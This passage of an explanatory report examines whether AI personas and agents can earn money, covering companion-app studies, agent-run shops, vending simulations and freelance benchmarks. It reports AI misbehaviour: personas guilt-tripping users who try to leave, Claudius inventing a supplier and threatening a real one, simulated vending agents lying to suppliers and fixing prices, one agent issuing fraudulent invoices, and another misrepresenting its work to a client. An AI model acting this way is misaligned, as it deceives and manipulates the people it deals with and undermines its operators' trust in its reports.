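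The comparison probably exaggerates the appeal of flattery. In a preprint of the same work, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that one chatbot was told to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. Many people would rather return to the first, but we don't know whether they would prefer it to a polite and balanced adviser. The researchers left out a neutral version because participants tended to read neutral answers as approval.

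*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing lasting attachment. Its five studies had 3,075 participants, and one followed a representative sample of Americans for three weeks. By the end, people who had used a sycophantic chatbot were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. When participants could choose among response styles, most picked the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because they thought its advice was better.

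A chatbot can also seek closeness without praising the user. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports an experiment that adjusted a model's internal activity to make it pursue a relationship more or less strongly. Among people who talked to the relationship-seeking versions, the stated intention to seek AI companionship in future was 5.83 percentage points higher. The evidence from behavior was weaker. When given the option, 44 percent of participants said goodbye to the AI, but on average people were not significantly more likely to do so with the relationship-seeking versions than with the relationship-avoiding ones.

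No one in these experiments was asked to pay. A direct test would be to randomly assign subscribers to a flattering or a more candid version of the same persona and compare renewal rates. A companion app company could easily do this but would have little reason to publish the result.

### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai make money from conversations with a persona through subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how six of these apps respond when a user tries to leave. They collected 200 conversations on each app in which GPT-4o, playing the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a persona and then said goodbye.

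On five of the apps, 37.4 percent of the replies used guilt, pleading or similar pressure to keep the user from leaving. The rate ranged from 13.5 percent on Chai to 59 percent on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, produced no such replies. Flourish also sold no premium extras at the time, so its business model as well as its purpose may explain the difference.

The researchers then tried five of these tactics on 1,161 American adults. Each participant chatted with a bot for 15 minutes, sent it a scripted goodbye and received either a kind farewell or a manipulative reply. They could then leave or keep talking for up to ten more minutes. In a separate study, another 1,137 adults read a short exchange like this with an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

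| Reply to the goodbye | Average time spent afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hint that the bot has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| Complaint that the user hasn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
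| Plea that the bot exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |

The hint kept people in the conversation longest and did not significantly increase their intention to quit. Those who stayed to hear it were curious but did not report enjoying the conversation more. The plea kept people only 26 seconds longer and raised their intention to quit by 24 points. This is a bad sign for a persona that hopes to raise money by begging for its existence, although these participants did not know the bot, and someone who had talked to it every day for months might react differently.

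People who stayed in the conversation were also often reluctant. The researchers read 250 exchanges in which people kept writing after a manipulative reply, and in three-quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving.

An extra minute of conversation earns money directly only if the app shows advertisements. With subscriptions, the important number is how long people keep paying. If a fixed share c of subscribers cancels each month and the monthly price is p, an average subscriber eventually pays:

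p / c

A subscriber who pays $10 a month brings in an average of $100 in total if 10 percent of subscribers cancel each month. That total would rise to $125 if attachment reduced the cancellation rate to 8 percent, but fall to $67 if pushy behavior raised it to 15 percent. A tactic that lengthens almost every chat can therefore still lose money. De Freitas and colleagues note that companion apps often have very long sessions but eventually lose many of their users.

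### Private relationships and public spreading

*Persona Parasitology* (2026), an essay that builds on Lopez's work, uses biology to predict which personas will do the most harm. A parasite that takes more from its host may reproduce faster, but it fails if the host dies before passing it on. Parasites that rely on long, close contact with a host therefore tend to evolve to do less damage than those that can spread without a healthy host.

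The essay treats the underlying pattern of ideas as the parasite, and the persona as a symptom of it. On this view, a kind and sincere persona can still belong to a pattern that spreads by exploiting people. The essay then applies the biological rule to the ways in which these patterns travel:

- In a private relationship that lasts for months, the user has to remain well enough to keep coming back, so milder personas should do better.
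- If the user spreads the pattern by posting in public, they need to function only long enough to post. Visible distress might put some readers off, but it could also attract attention.
- If the pattern spreads through the training data of future models, the user's condition hardly matters once the text is online.

The essay doesn't apply this to income, but the idea extends fairly directly. A subscription is a lasting private relationship, and the payments stop if the user loses their job, goes into hospital or comes to resent the persona. One-off gifts are closer to public spreading. A persona that depends on gifts must keep finding new people to impress, but it loses little if a past donor regrets the gift. Subscriptions should therefore favor steady, agreeable characters, and gifts should favor spectacle. Truth Terminal, which received a large grant from one admirer and tokens from strangers,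 fits the gift pattern.

A milder persona can still do harm. The essay warns of personas that win as much devotion as possible while leaving their users just able to function, and such users could keep paying for years. Ibrahim and colleagues found a drop in users' satisfaction with other people, which would help a subscription business because lonelier customers have fewer alternatives.

*Persona Parasitology* proposed checking its main prediction in late 2026. If selection is strong, there should by then be distinct varieties of persona, each suited to one way of spreading and perhaps to one kind of user. If personas still share the same style, behavior and audience, that would be evidence against the prediction. The essay notes that a small or shrinking population might not go through enough generations for a fair test.

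### Training as a simpler explanation

Critics doubt that anything like natural selection is happening among personas. A language model's behavior comes from its training, first on predicting text and then on producing answers that score well. One commenter on the essay argued that a model trained to win approval or hold attention would learn to use vague spiritual language whenever a conversation turned spiritual, because some users respond strongly to it. The same model would then produce similar personas for thousands of people, even if no persona descended from another.

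One of Lopez's readers also questioned whether seeds pass on much information. If GPT-4o was already prone to produce Spiral Personas, a seed might merely trigger that tendency. Copies would then inherit little variation for selection to act on.

The essay's defenders reply that selection and deliberate design can work together, as they do in human culture, where people copied useful cooking methods for centuries without knowing why they worked. Selection could also act on companies, since a firm whose models please customers earns more and may train its next model the same way.

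If GPT-4o's training caused the personas, cases should fall as people lose access to the model, whereas personas that were spreading well on their own should move to other models and continue. Lopez found users transferring personas to other models, but she also saw the phenomenon decline noticeably from August 2025. A moderator of a Reddit forum about AI risk later estimated, without counting, that such posts had fallen to between a third and a half of their earlier level. Another person following individual cases found in December that only about half were still active.

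These reports only modestly favor the training explanation. They are informal, and paying users could still use GPT-4o for most of the period the reports cover. Reddit moderators were also removing such posts, and some users lost faith after catching their persona in an obvious lie.

The contrast between subscriptions and gifts holds even if the parasite theory is wrong. A company that trains its persona to increase renewals has a reason to avoid driving customers away, even if personas never compete. An operator who trains one to attract gifts from strangers has less reason to care what happens to the givers afterwards.

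## Can an AI agent run a shop at a profit?

AI agents can make a profit in a simulated vending business. Most of the real agent-run businesses with published results have lost money, and the best of them reported a profit that may not cover the cost of running the model. Agents give too much away to customers, and outside the simulation they also struggle to find enough customers to cover the cost of rent, stock and advertising.

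### Project Vend's first month

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. The staff called the agent Claudius. It was instructed to make a profit by stocking popular products, and told that it owned the business and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

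Claudius could search the web, change prices, and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. It also kept notes, because the shop's full history was too long for the model to read at once. Andon Labs' employees restocked the shelves for an hourly fee and also posed as the wholesaler without telling Claudius. Claudius's email tool could not send real emails.

The shop lost money. Anthropic shows the loss in a chart without stating a total, but describes the mistakes that caused it.

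Claudius's most expensive mistake was buying a large batch of tungsten cubes, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. An employee had jokingly asked for a cube, and others followed. Claudius quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost, then sold them for less than it had paid.

Discounts did more damage. Employees talked Claudius into issuing discount codes, and other customers used those codes to bargain down prices it had already quoted. It gave some goods away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. It also offered Anthropic employees 25 percent off, although they made up about 99 percent of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspects training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. Poor memory probably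 contributed, since Claudius did not reliably learn from its mistakes.

Claudius also missed chances to earn money. A customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, when six cans sell online for $15. Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It kept charging $3 for Coke Zero after a customer pointed out that the staff refrigerator next to the shop held the same drink for free. It raised a price in response to demand only once, on a citrus fruit, from $2.50 to $2.95. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist.

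On March 31, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with "Sarah" from Andon Labs, but no such person existed. When a real employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have signed its contract in person at the cartoon Simpsons' home address. The next morning it promised to deliver orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then claimed, also falsely, that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke, and went back to running the shop. Anthropic does not know what set off the episode. It had no obvious effect on the shop's accounts, but threatening a real supplier this way might have ended the relationship.

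### What improved in the second phase

Anthropic published its second report on the shop, also titled *Project Vend*, in December 2025. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0, and later on Sonnet 4.5. It had a database of customers, suppliers and orders, and its stock records showed what it had paid for each item. It could check prices online with a browser, and it could send payment links so that customers paid before it ordered their goods. The business added a second machine in San Francisco and one each in New York and London.

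The financial results were better. Anthropic reports that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared across all the sites as the phase went on. Its charts show profits, but the company concedes that the business could not yet reliably make a profit on even its most popular items.

Anthropic had also given Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and in both cases the shop gave up the entire payment. In one message, Cash miscalculated the gap between its quarterly target of $15,000 and its revenue so far of $2,649.20 by about $64. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence"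 until morning. Anthropic concludes that the shop may have begun to make money despite Cash, which ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots.

A third agent, Clothius, designed and ordered custom merchandise, and many of its products made a decent profit. It even made money on some tungsten cubes, and doing so became much easier after Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine to engrave them.

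Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions at overlapping times, so its results can't show how much each contributed. It says one of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to research the price and delivery time before answering a customer's request for a new product. Prices rose and waits got longer, but the quotes became realistic. Showing Claudius what its stock cost also addressed its tendency to set prices without knowing the costs. A newer model probably follows such procedures better, but the older one might also have stopped selling cubes at a loss if its software had displayed what they cost.

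Some of the improvement came from people. Claudius still had no access to a payment interface, so a human saw every purchase before it happened. Staff delivered goods and stacked shelves, and they also stopped several bad decisions:

- Claudius and Cash were ready to agree a fixed price for a January delivery of onions until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.
- After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire the employee who had reported it as a security officer for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage.
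- During a vote on what to call the manager agent, an employee convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", and then suggested "Big Mihir" instead, after a colleague. Claudius confused naming the agent with choosing a chief executive and announced that Mihir had won the job. The people overseeing the project had to reverse the appointment.

Customers had also begun to tire of asking for discounts, which would have raised profits even if the agent had not improved. The agent did worse with new customers when Anthropic lent the system to reporters at the Wall Street Journal. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, it started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

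Neither of Anthropic's reports mentions the cost of running Claude, so the charted profit is probably the trading profit before that cost. It therefore can't show that the shop met the break-even condition. The cost might be small for an agent that answers a few orders a day, but it would rise if two agents wrote to each other all night without selling anything.

### A simulated year of vending

In a simulation, researchers can change the model while keeping the tools and rules fixed, which Project Vend did not do. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) introduced a simulated vending business, partly to test whether models can acquire capital, which many hypothetical scenarios of dangerous AI require. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini made a profit in most runs. But every model had some runs in which it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or fell into a loop of irrelevant messages,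 and it rarely recovered.

In the current version, described in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as possible. It finds suppliers on the internet, negotiates by email, moves goods from storage to the vending machine, and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Some suppliers overcharge, switch the goods or go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The machine costs $2 a day, and a run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year.

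In late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra held first place with an average of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) also gives the cost of using some of the models for a full run, at their developers' list prices:

| Model | Average final balance | Cost of the model per run | Gain after subtracting that cost and the initial $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $810 | $14,205 |
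| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $104 | $13,824 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $476 | $8,259 |

All three would easily cover their own computing costs. The figures in the last column may even be too low. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, an unofficial summary, reports that the agent's instructions mention a charge of $100 per million tokens written. If the simulation already deducts that charge from the balance, the last column counts the cost of the model twice.

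Better models account for much of the progress in the simulation. Grok 4.3 finished with $35, less than it started with, while Grok 4.7 averaged $10,537. But newer models do not always earn more. Opus 5.5 made about $1,900 less than Opus 5. Models also still have plenty of room to improve. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, roughly four times Astra's balance.

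The simulation is easier than a real shop in two important ways. The machine already has a location with passing customers, and it costs only $730 a year. Its customers also don't spend months in a chat channel trying to talk the shopkeeper into giving them free goods, so the simulation barely tests the weakness that hurt Claudius most.

Some models may also recognize the test. In *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recalled details of the benchmark's published design and treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap. It placed orders too small for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and came twelfth. An agent that was this suspicious of a real supplier would lose discounts too, but the score doesn't establish whether it would be as suspicious outside a test.

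### Lying and price-fixing

Claudius lost money by being too generous, whereas several later models raised their simulated profits by cheating. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's written reasoning shows it made the number up on purpose.

By that standard, Opus 5.5 lied to suppliers. In one run it told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged about a fifth less than it really had. In another it was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, a price its current supplier had refused to give it. The new supplier matched the $1.00 price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't been charged for. Grok 4.7 recorded a policy of hiding duplicate shipments in its notes and refused most customers' refund requests.

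In the Arena version of the test, several agents run machines at the same location and can email one another, and some agents used this to fix prices. Futurism describes Claude Opus 4.6 organizing a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. The model also steered competitors toward expensive suppliers and months later denied doing so. Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its games. These agreements did not always last. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon undercut it.

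The instructions tell the agent that only its final balance counts, which encourages single-mindedness. Even so, agents did not need to be dishonest to score well. Andon Labs says that GPT-6 Astra, the leader, never lied. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times. But good conduct did not guarantee a high score. In *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), Andon Labs reports that Opus 4.8 behaved better than several earlier Claude models but was much worse at making money than Opus 4.7.

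### Real shops and businesses in 2026

Andon Labs had installed seven real vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies by August 2025, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes the company's later project, Andon Market, a San Francisco boutique that sells snacks, candles and books. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave a Claude-based agent named Luna $100,000, a corporate card and human employees. The founders want to find out where such an agent fails, so they may tolerate losses that would close an ordinary shop.

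Luna chose the stock, hired decorators and interviewed job applicants. It ordered too many kinds of scented candle and at first scheduled too few people for busy weekends. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, relaying a Bloomberg report, put the shop's early loss at about $13,000 and gave Luna's estimate that it needed to earn about $500 a day to break even. Rent is about $250 a day. If Luna meant $500 in sales, the other $250 would have to pay for both the goods and the staff, which looks like too little. The estimate is more plausible if Luna meant $500 after paying for the goods.

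After four months Andon Market was down $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which is based on New York Times reporting. Four months' rent comes to $30,000, so the shop would probably have lost money even without paying rent. At the same rate of loss, the remaining $38,000 would last about two and a half months. GPT-6 Astra's gain from a full year of simulated vending would cover about two months of the shop's rent.

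Luna was as lenient with employees as Claudius had been with customers. It approved every request for time off, including some at such short notice that the shop had to close for lack of staff. Employees arrived late 27 times, and Luna replied with some version of "no worries". It eventually dismissed a worker. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and that Luna had forgotten its own attendance policy and needed a reminder.

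Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm run by an agent named Mona. Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs* reports sales of 44,000 Swedish kronor (more than $4,000) and mentions an event that Mona ran at a loss for publicity. Neither the sales figure nor the headline of PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) shows whether the café made a profit, because that also depends on its rent, wages and ingredient costs.

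Two experiments gave agents no shop to run and let them invent their own businesses. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each received $300, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had earned nothing and had spent about $360 on purchases. Running the models cost another $2,800, or about $5.50 an hour for each agent, even though almost all of them chose to sleep for most of the time. One agent, running on the model Qwen 3.8, fraudulently invoiced strangers $12,431 for work it had not done. The researchers voided the invoices immediately.

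In late 2026, Andon Labs ran a stricter test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which three models started five businesses each. Under the rules described in Faisal's *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026), each business had $1,000, a bank account and a website, and no human could help. The agents could not send unsolicited messages, and they had to deliver within 24 hours and offer something a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) counts 12 orders and $698 in revenue.

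| Model | Businesses | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 5 | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5 | 1 | $256 |

All 15 businesses lost money, and the model that sold nothing came first because it spent the least. According to 新智元, Astra had calculated that doing nothing would bring the highest profit, a conclusion Andon Labs attributed more to pessimism than to data. The calculation was correct for the 77-hour test. But a new business pays for its website and first advertisements before it has regular customers, so a longer test might favor Claude, which found some buyers.

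In each case, the agent could spend money, but the company operating it could take that power away. Andon Labs holds the lease on Andon Market and legally employs the staff, so any profit Luna made would go to the company.

### Why eagerness to please is expensive

In Anthropic's view, its agents made business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. A small favor to a customer can take a large share of the profit. If m is the share of the price that remains after paying for the goods, and d is the discount as a share of the price, the shop gives away this fraction of its profit on each sale:

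d / m

To earn the same total as before, it must multiply its sales by:

m / (m − d)

Suppose a snack costs the shop $2 and sells for $3, so that m is one-third. A 25 percent discount lowers the price to $2.25 and the profit from $1 to 25 cents, so the shop must sell four times as many snacks to earn the same total profit. At the 50 percent margin that Seymour Cash required, it would have to sell twice as many. An ordinary shop might attract some of those extra buyers with lower prices, but Claudius was already selling to almost everyone it could reach, the people in one office.

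Telling an agent to bargain aggressively may not help much. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents bought and sold personal belongings for 69 employees, who described their wishes in advance and could not intervene. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Some employees asked for aggressive bargaining, but this had no significant effect on whether their goods sold. It also had no significant effect on prices after accounting for the higher asking prices those employees had set.

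The choice of model mattered more. In parallel runs, Anthropic randomly assigned some employees Claude Opus 4.5 and others the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more and bought it for $2.45 less, when the average price was about $20. One broken bicycle sold for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku. Employees with Haiku rated their deals just as fair, so an owner might not notice an agent bargaining badly.

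Project Deal took place among colleagues who had little reason to exploit one another, and it tested a general style of bargaining. In Project Vend, more specific instructions did reduce discounts, and requiring price research helped even more. An operator could also have the checkout software reject any price below cost, however persuasive the customer was. This would not prevent bad purchases or unwise refunds.

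The same eagerness helps a persona that earns its money from attention. Cheng and colleagues found that people expected to return to a chatbot that agreed with them. At the MiniMax prices used earlier, a companion's reply costs less than half a cent whether or not it flatters the user, while an AI shopkeeper that agrees to give away a tungsten cube loses the price of the cube.

Agent-run shops may earn some of their income from attention. Anthropic's employees enjoyed trying to trick Claudius, and visitors to Andon Market may buy a candle partly because an AI chose it. This interest may not last. Anthropic's employees played fewer tricks on Claudius once an AI shopkeeper had become a normal part of the office.

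## Can AI agents live on freelance work and other paid services?

AI agents can complete some real freelance projects, but no independently checked trial has shown an agent living on the proceeds. On a test made from such projects, the best agent matched human professionals 2.5 percent of the time in October 2025, and the best score had risen to 15.8 percent by July 2026. Agents that looked for paid work in real markets mostly earned little or nothing, often because they could not find a client or open an account.

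### The Remote Labor Index

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested agents on 240 projects, most of which they bought from freelancers on Upwork, a large online marketplace. Each project came with written instructions, any files needed, and the work a professional had produced. The projects included floor plans, web games, advertisements, sound effects and data analysis. The median project had taken the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Together the projects had cost $143,991, an average of about $600.

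An agent received the instructions and files and had to hand in finished work. Three people compared its work with the professional's and decided by majority whether it met the instructions equally well and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The evaluators agreed 94.4 percent of the time and spent about 11 minutes on each judgment. A real client might be more lenient without a professional version for comparison, but would also have much more time to find faults.

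The best agent, a commercial product called Manus, produced passing work on 2.5 percent of the projects, or six of the 240. Nearly half of the submissions the researchers reviewed were of poor quality, and more than a third were incomplete. Some videos ran for eight seconds instead of eight minutes. The agents did best at sound editing, logos, written reports and code for interactive charts.

Manus scored $1,720 on the index's "dollars earned" measure. This is the total that human professionals had charged for the projects Manus completed, an average of about $287 each, and no client paid it to Manus. The total comes to about $7 for each of the 240 attempts, so even if clients had paid in full, Manus would have made a profit only if an average attempt cost less than $7. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the index's public leaderboard, gives the spending limit as $30 per project.

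Claude Fable 5 holds the record of 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Opus 4.8 reached 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 6.3 percent. Fable 5 still led on September 7, when 9am.works' *Can AI agents replace freelancers?* (2026) checked the leaderboard. Scores rose both because the models improved and because the Center gave the newer agents more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticized each draft until it approved one or the money ran out.

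Those improvements cost money. The Center capped spending at $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, whose developer charges more per token. If Fable 5's successful projects had the average price of $600, it would earn about $95 per attempt, counting failures. If they were as cheap as the ones Manus completed, it would earn about $45. The Center set the caps high enough that most projects would finish without reaching them, so the caps don't show how much Fable 5 actually spent, and it could have made a modest profit or a heavy loss.

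But a freelancer doesn't have to accept every kind of job. An agent that took only sound editing and charts might succeed far more often than one that also had to design engagement rings. It could also avoid submitting bad work if it could tell which work was bad. The Center found that agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work, and that an AI judge was not much better. The judge approved 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people approved 6.25 percent. Even if the judge had approved every acceptable project, about two-thirds of the work it approved would have been unacceptable.

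In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 was supposed to supply a realistic picture of its 3D model of a bathroom. Instead, it used an image generator to make an attractive picture and submitted that with a crude, misshapen model. A judge has to open the model to notice the mismatch. A client who did so would have good grounds to refuse payment.

Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even a high score would not mean agents could do a digital job from end to end, because the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires talking to a client or working in a team. But they also left out programming for the back end, the part of software that users don't see, because evaluators could not easily judge it through a website. Leaving it out probably makes agents look worse, since programming is one of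 the things they do best.

### SWE-Lancer and paper earnings

OpenAI's SWE-Lancer, released in 2025, is a similar test for programming. *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025) reports that it uses more than 1,400 software tasks from Upwork, worth $1 million in total, and that leading models at first failed most of them. The tasks range from $50 bug fixes to a $32,000 feature, according to LLM Stats' *SWE-Lancer (IC-Diamond subset)*. For coding tasks, automated tests run the finished software, and experienced engineers checked those tests three times. In other tasks, the model acts as a manager and chooses between proposals.

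Scores on the coding tasks have risen quickly. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 81.4 percent on a subset called IC Diamond, up from 76 percent for its predecessor, according to Digital Applied, which cites figures from OpenAI's launch of the model in February 2026.

The 81.4 percent score is a share of the tasks, not of the listed money, and one $32,000 feature is worth as much as 640 fixes at $50. More importantly, the clients have already paid the freelancers who did the work. To earn such a payment, a model would have to win the job against other applicants and persuade the client to give it access to the company's code.

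*Can AI Freelancers Compete?* introduces more than 1,100 tasks of its own, and their prices are estimates, which puts them even further from real income. The dollar totals on all of these tests describe how much the completed tasks were worth to somebody, but the agents received no money they could spend on servers.

### Attempts to earn in real markets

Most accounts of agents trying to earn real income come from the people who run them or from blog posts written in an agent's voice. No outsider checked the figures, so even the modest ones may be wrong.

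Some software projects offer a bounty, a fixed reward for fixing a bug or adding a feature. Bounties seem well suited to agents because they require no interview and an agent can often test its own code. Koylan's *Building a Self-Sustaining AI* describes an agent called ClawdBot that proposed more than 30 code changes over 182 rounds of work. The projects accepted three, but ClawdBot earned nothing. *I Set Up an AI Agent to Hunt for Online Income* reports that another agent earned nothing from code bounties in its first week. Its operator had told it to avoid any platform that checks identity.

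There are also marketplaces built for agents. In *Where Can an AI Agent Actually Earn Money in 2026?*, sami openlife, a blogger who claims to be an agent with $600 to live on, describes joining the NEAR AI Agent Market. The site had 931 agents and 2,700 jobs worth $16,300 in total, or about $6 per job and $17.50 per agent. At MiniMax's claimed price of a dollar an hour, $17.50 would pay for less than a day of computing. Sami offered to write an article for $5, but the site rejected the bid because Sami had no working payout account.

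Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* reports that a Japanese research team gave six agents $600 each, and that only one, Sami, survived. It cautions that one survivor is a small sample. Sami may have found customers, but its survival doesn't prove that it earned anything, because it could have stretched the $600 by running only part of the time. If an agent cost a dollar an hour to run, $600 would last about three and a half weeks of continuous use, or five months at four hours a day.

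Kai, another blogger presented as an agent, recommends joining the new marketplaces early but admits that being visible on them doesn't pay the bills. Kai had not yet reached its goal of covering its own computing costs.

Claims of large earnings deserve more suspicion than reports of failure, because a person who announces that an agent is making money may be selling a guide to doing the same, a token named after the agent, or the computing power it runs on. Reports of zero income are less useful for selling these things, but they can also be self-serving. ClawdBot published articles as part of its campaign to support itself, and a story about a program struggling to survive may attract more readers than one about a program that fixes bugs.

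Trading appears to let an agent earn money without finding clients, but it requires capital. Qu and colleagues point to research on agents that trade stocks and cryptocurrencies, and they cite Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. If an agent has $600 and its computing costs $168 a week, it must make a 28 percent profit every week just to cover that cost. With $100,000, it would need less than 0.2 percent a week. Trading could therefore support an agent that already has a lot of capital much more easily than it could help an agent with little capital build up more.

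Tests of a trading strategy on past prices are weak evidence about whether an AI agent could fund itself by trading. An operator can try many strategies and report the one that would have worked, and simulated trades don't move the price the way real ones can. Trading profits fit neither of the two main routes, because the person on the other side of the trade isn't paying for work or for a persona.

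### Automaton

Conway Research released Automaton, the agent that stops when its wallet is empty, in February 2026. In the project's description, *automaton*, Conway Research also says that it runs continuously, improves and copies itself, and needs no human operator. Tiphis's *Surviving as an AI Agent* is written in the voice of an agent on Conway Cloud, the project's hosting service. The agent pays for a virtual computer and the use of a language model with USDC, a cryptocurrency designed to stay at one dollar.

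The stopping rule guarantees only that a running copy still has money. It does not guarantee that the copy earned any. If a copy starts with a balance B, costs c an hour to run and earns r an hour, and c is greater than r, it will last for this many hours:

B / (c − r)

Tiphis claims more than 230 hours of operation. At a dollar an hour, a $230 deposit from the owner would have covered that even if the agent earned nothing. The owner could also keep adding money.

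Public blockchain records could help show whether customers or the owner fund each copy. An investigator could list the payments into the copy's wallet and try to separate the customers' from the owner's, as Hu and Rong traced the money of Spore.fun's agents. But an owner could pay from a second wallet and pass as a customer.

There appears to be no independent record of how many copies of Automaton have run, what they earned or how long they lasted. COAI Research's *Position* calls the project's central claim provocative and discusses its risks, but its analysis of what such agents could do doesn't show that any of them earns a living. Automaton's creator, who uses the name Sigil, has an interest in its popularity. Sigil announced that more servers had been bought for Conway Cloud to host more of the agents, and a hosting service can collect its fees whether the money comes from an agent's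 customers or from the agent's owner.

### AI Village

The organization AI Digest runs AI Village, where several agents each have a computer and the public can watch them work. It has had them try both routes, by raising money for charity and selling merchandise. The results are small, but AI Digest published them and had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* describes the first fundraiser, in 2025. Four agents worked about two hours a day for 30 days and raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the effective work. It set up the donation page, ran a Twitter account and sent out a press release. It also wrote thank-you emails to donors but made up the address to send them to. Reddit suspended another agent, o1, for being a bot.

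In June and July 2025, four agents competed to make the most profit from online stores. They designed products and sold them through Printful, a company that prints and ships each item to order. One of the organizers checked the accounts and announced the results, which appear in AI Digest's *Holiday*:

| Agent | Orders | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 24 | $564 | $126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8 | $198 | $68 |
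| o3 | 8 | $111 | $39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | $106 | $22 |

The agents had misread their own accounts; o3, for example, thought it had no orders. Without an accurate order count, an agent cannot tell whether it is breaking even. AI Digest's *Create your own merch store*, an AI-written history of the contest, contains similar errors, crediting Opus with 40 orders and stating that Gemini never listed a product.

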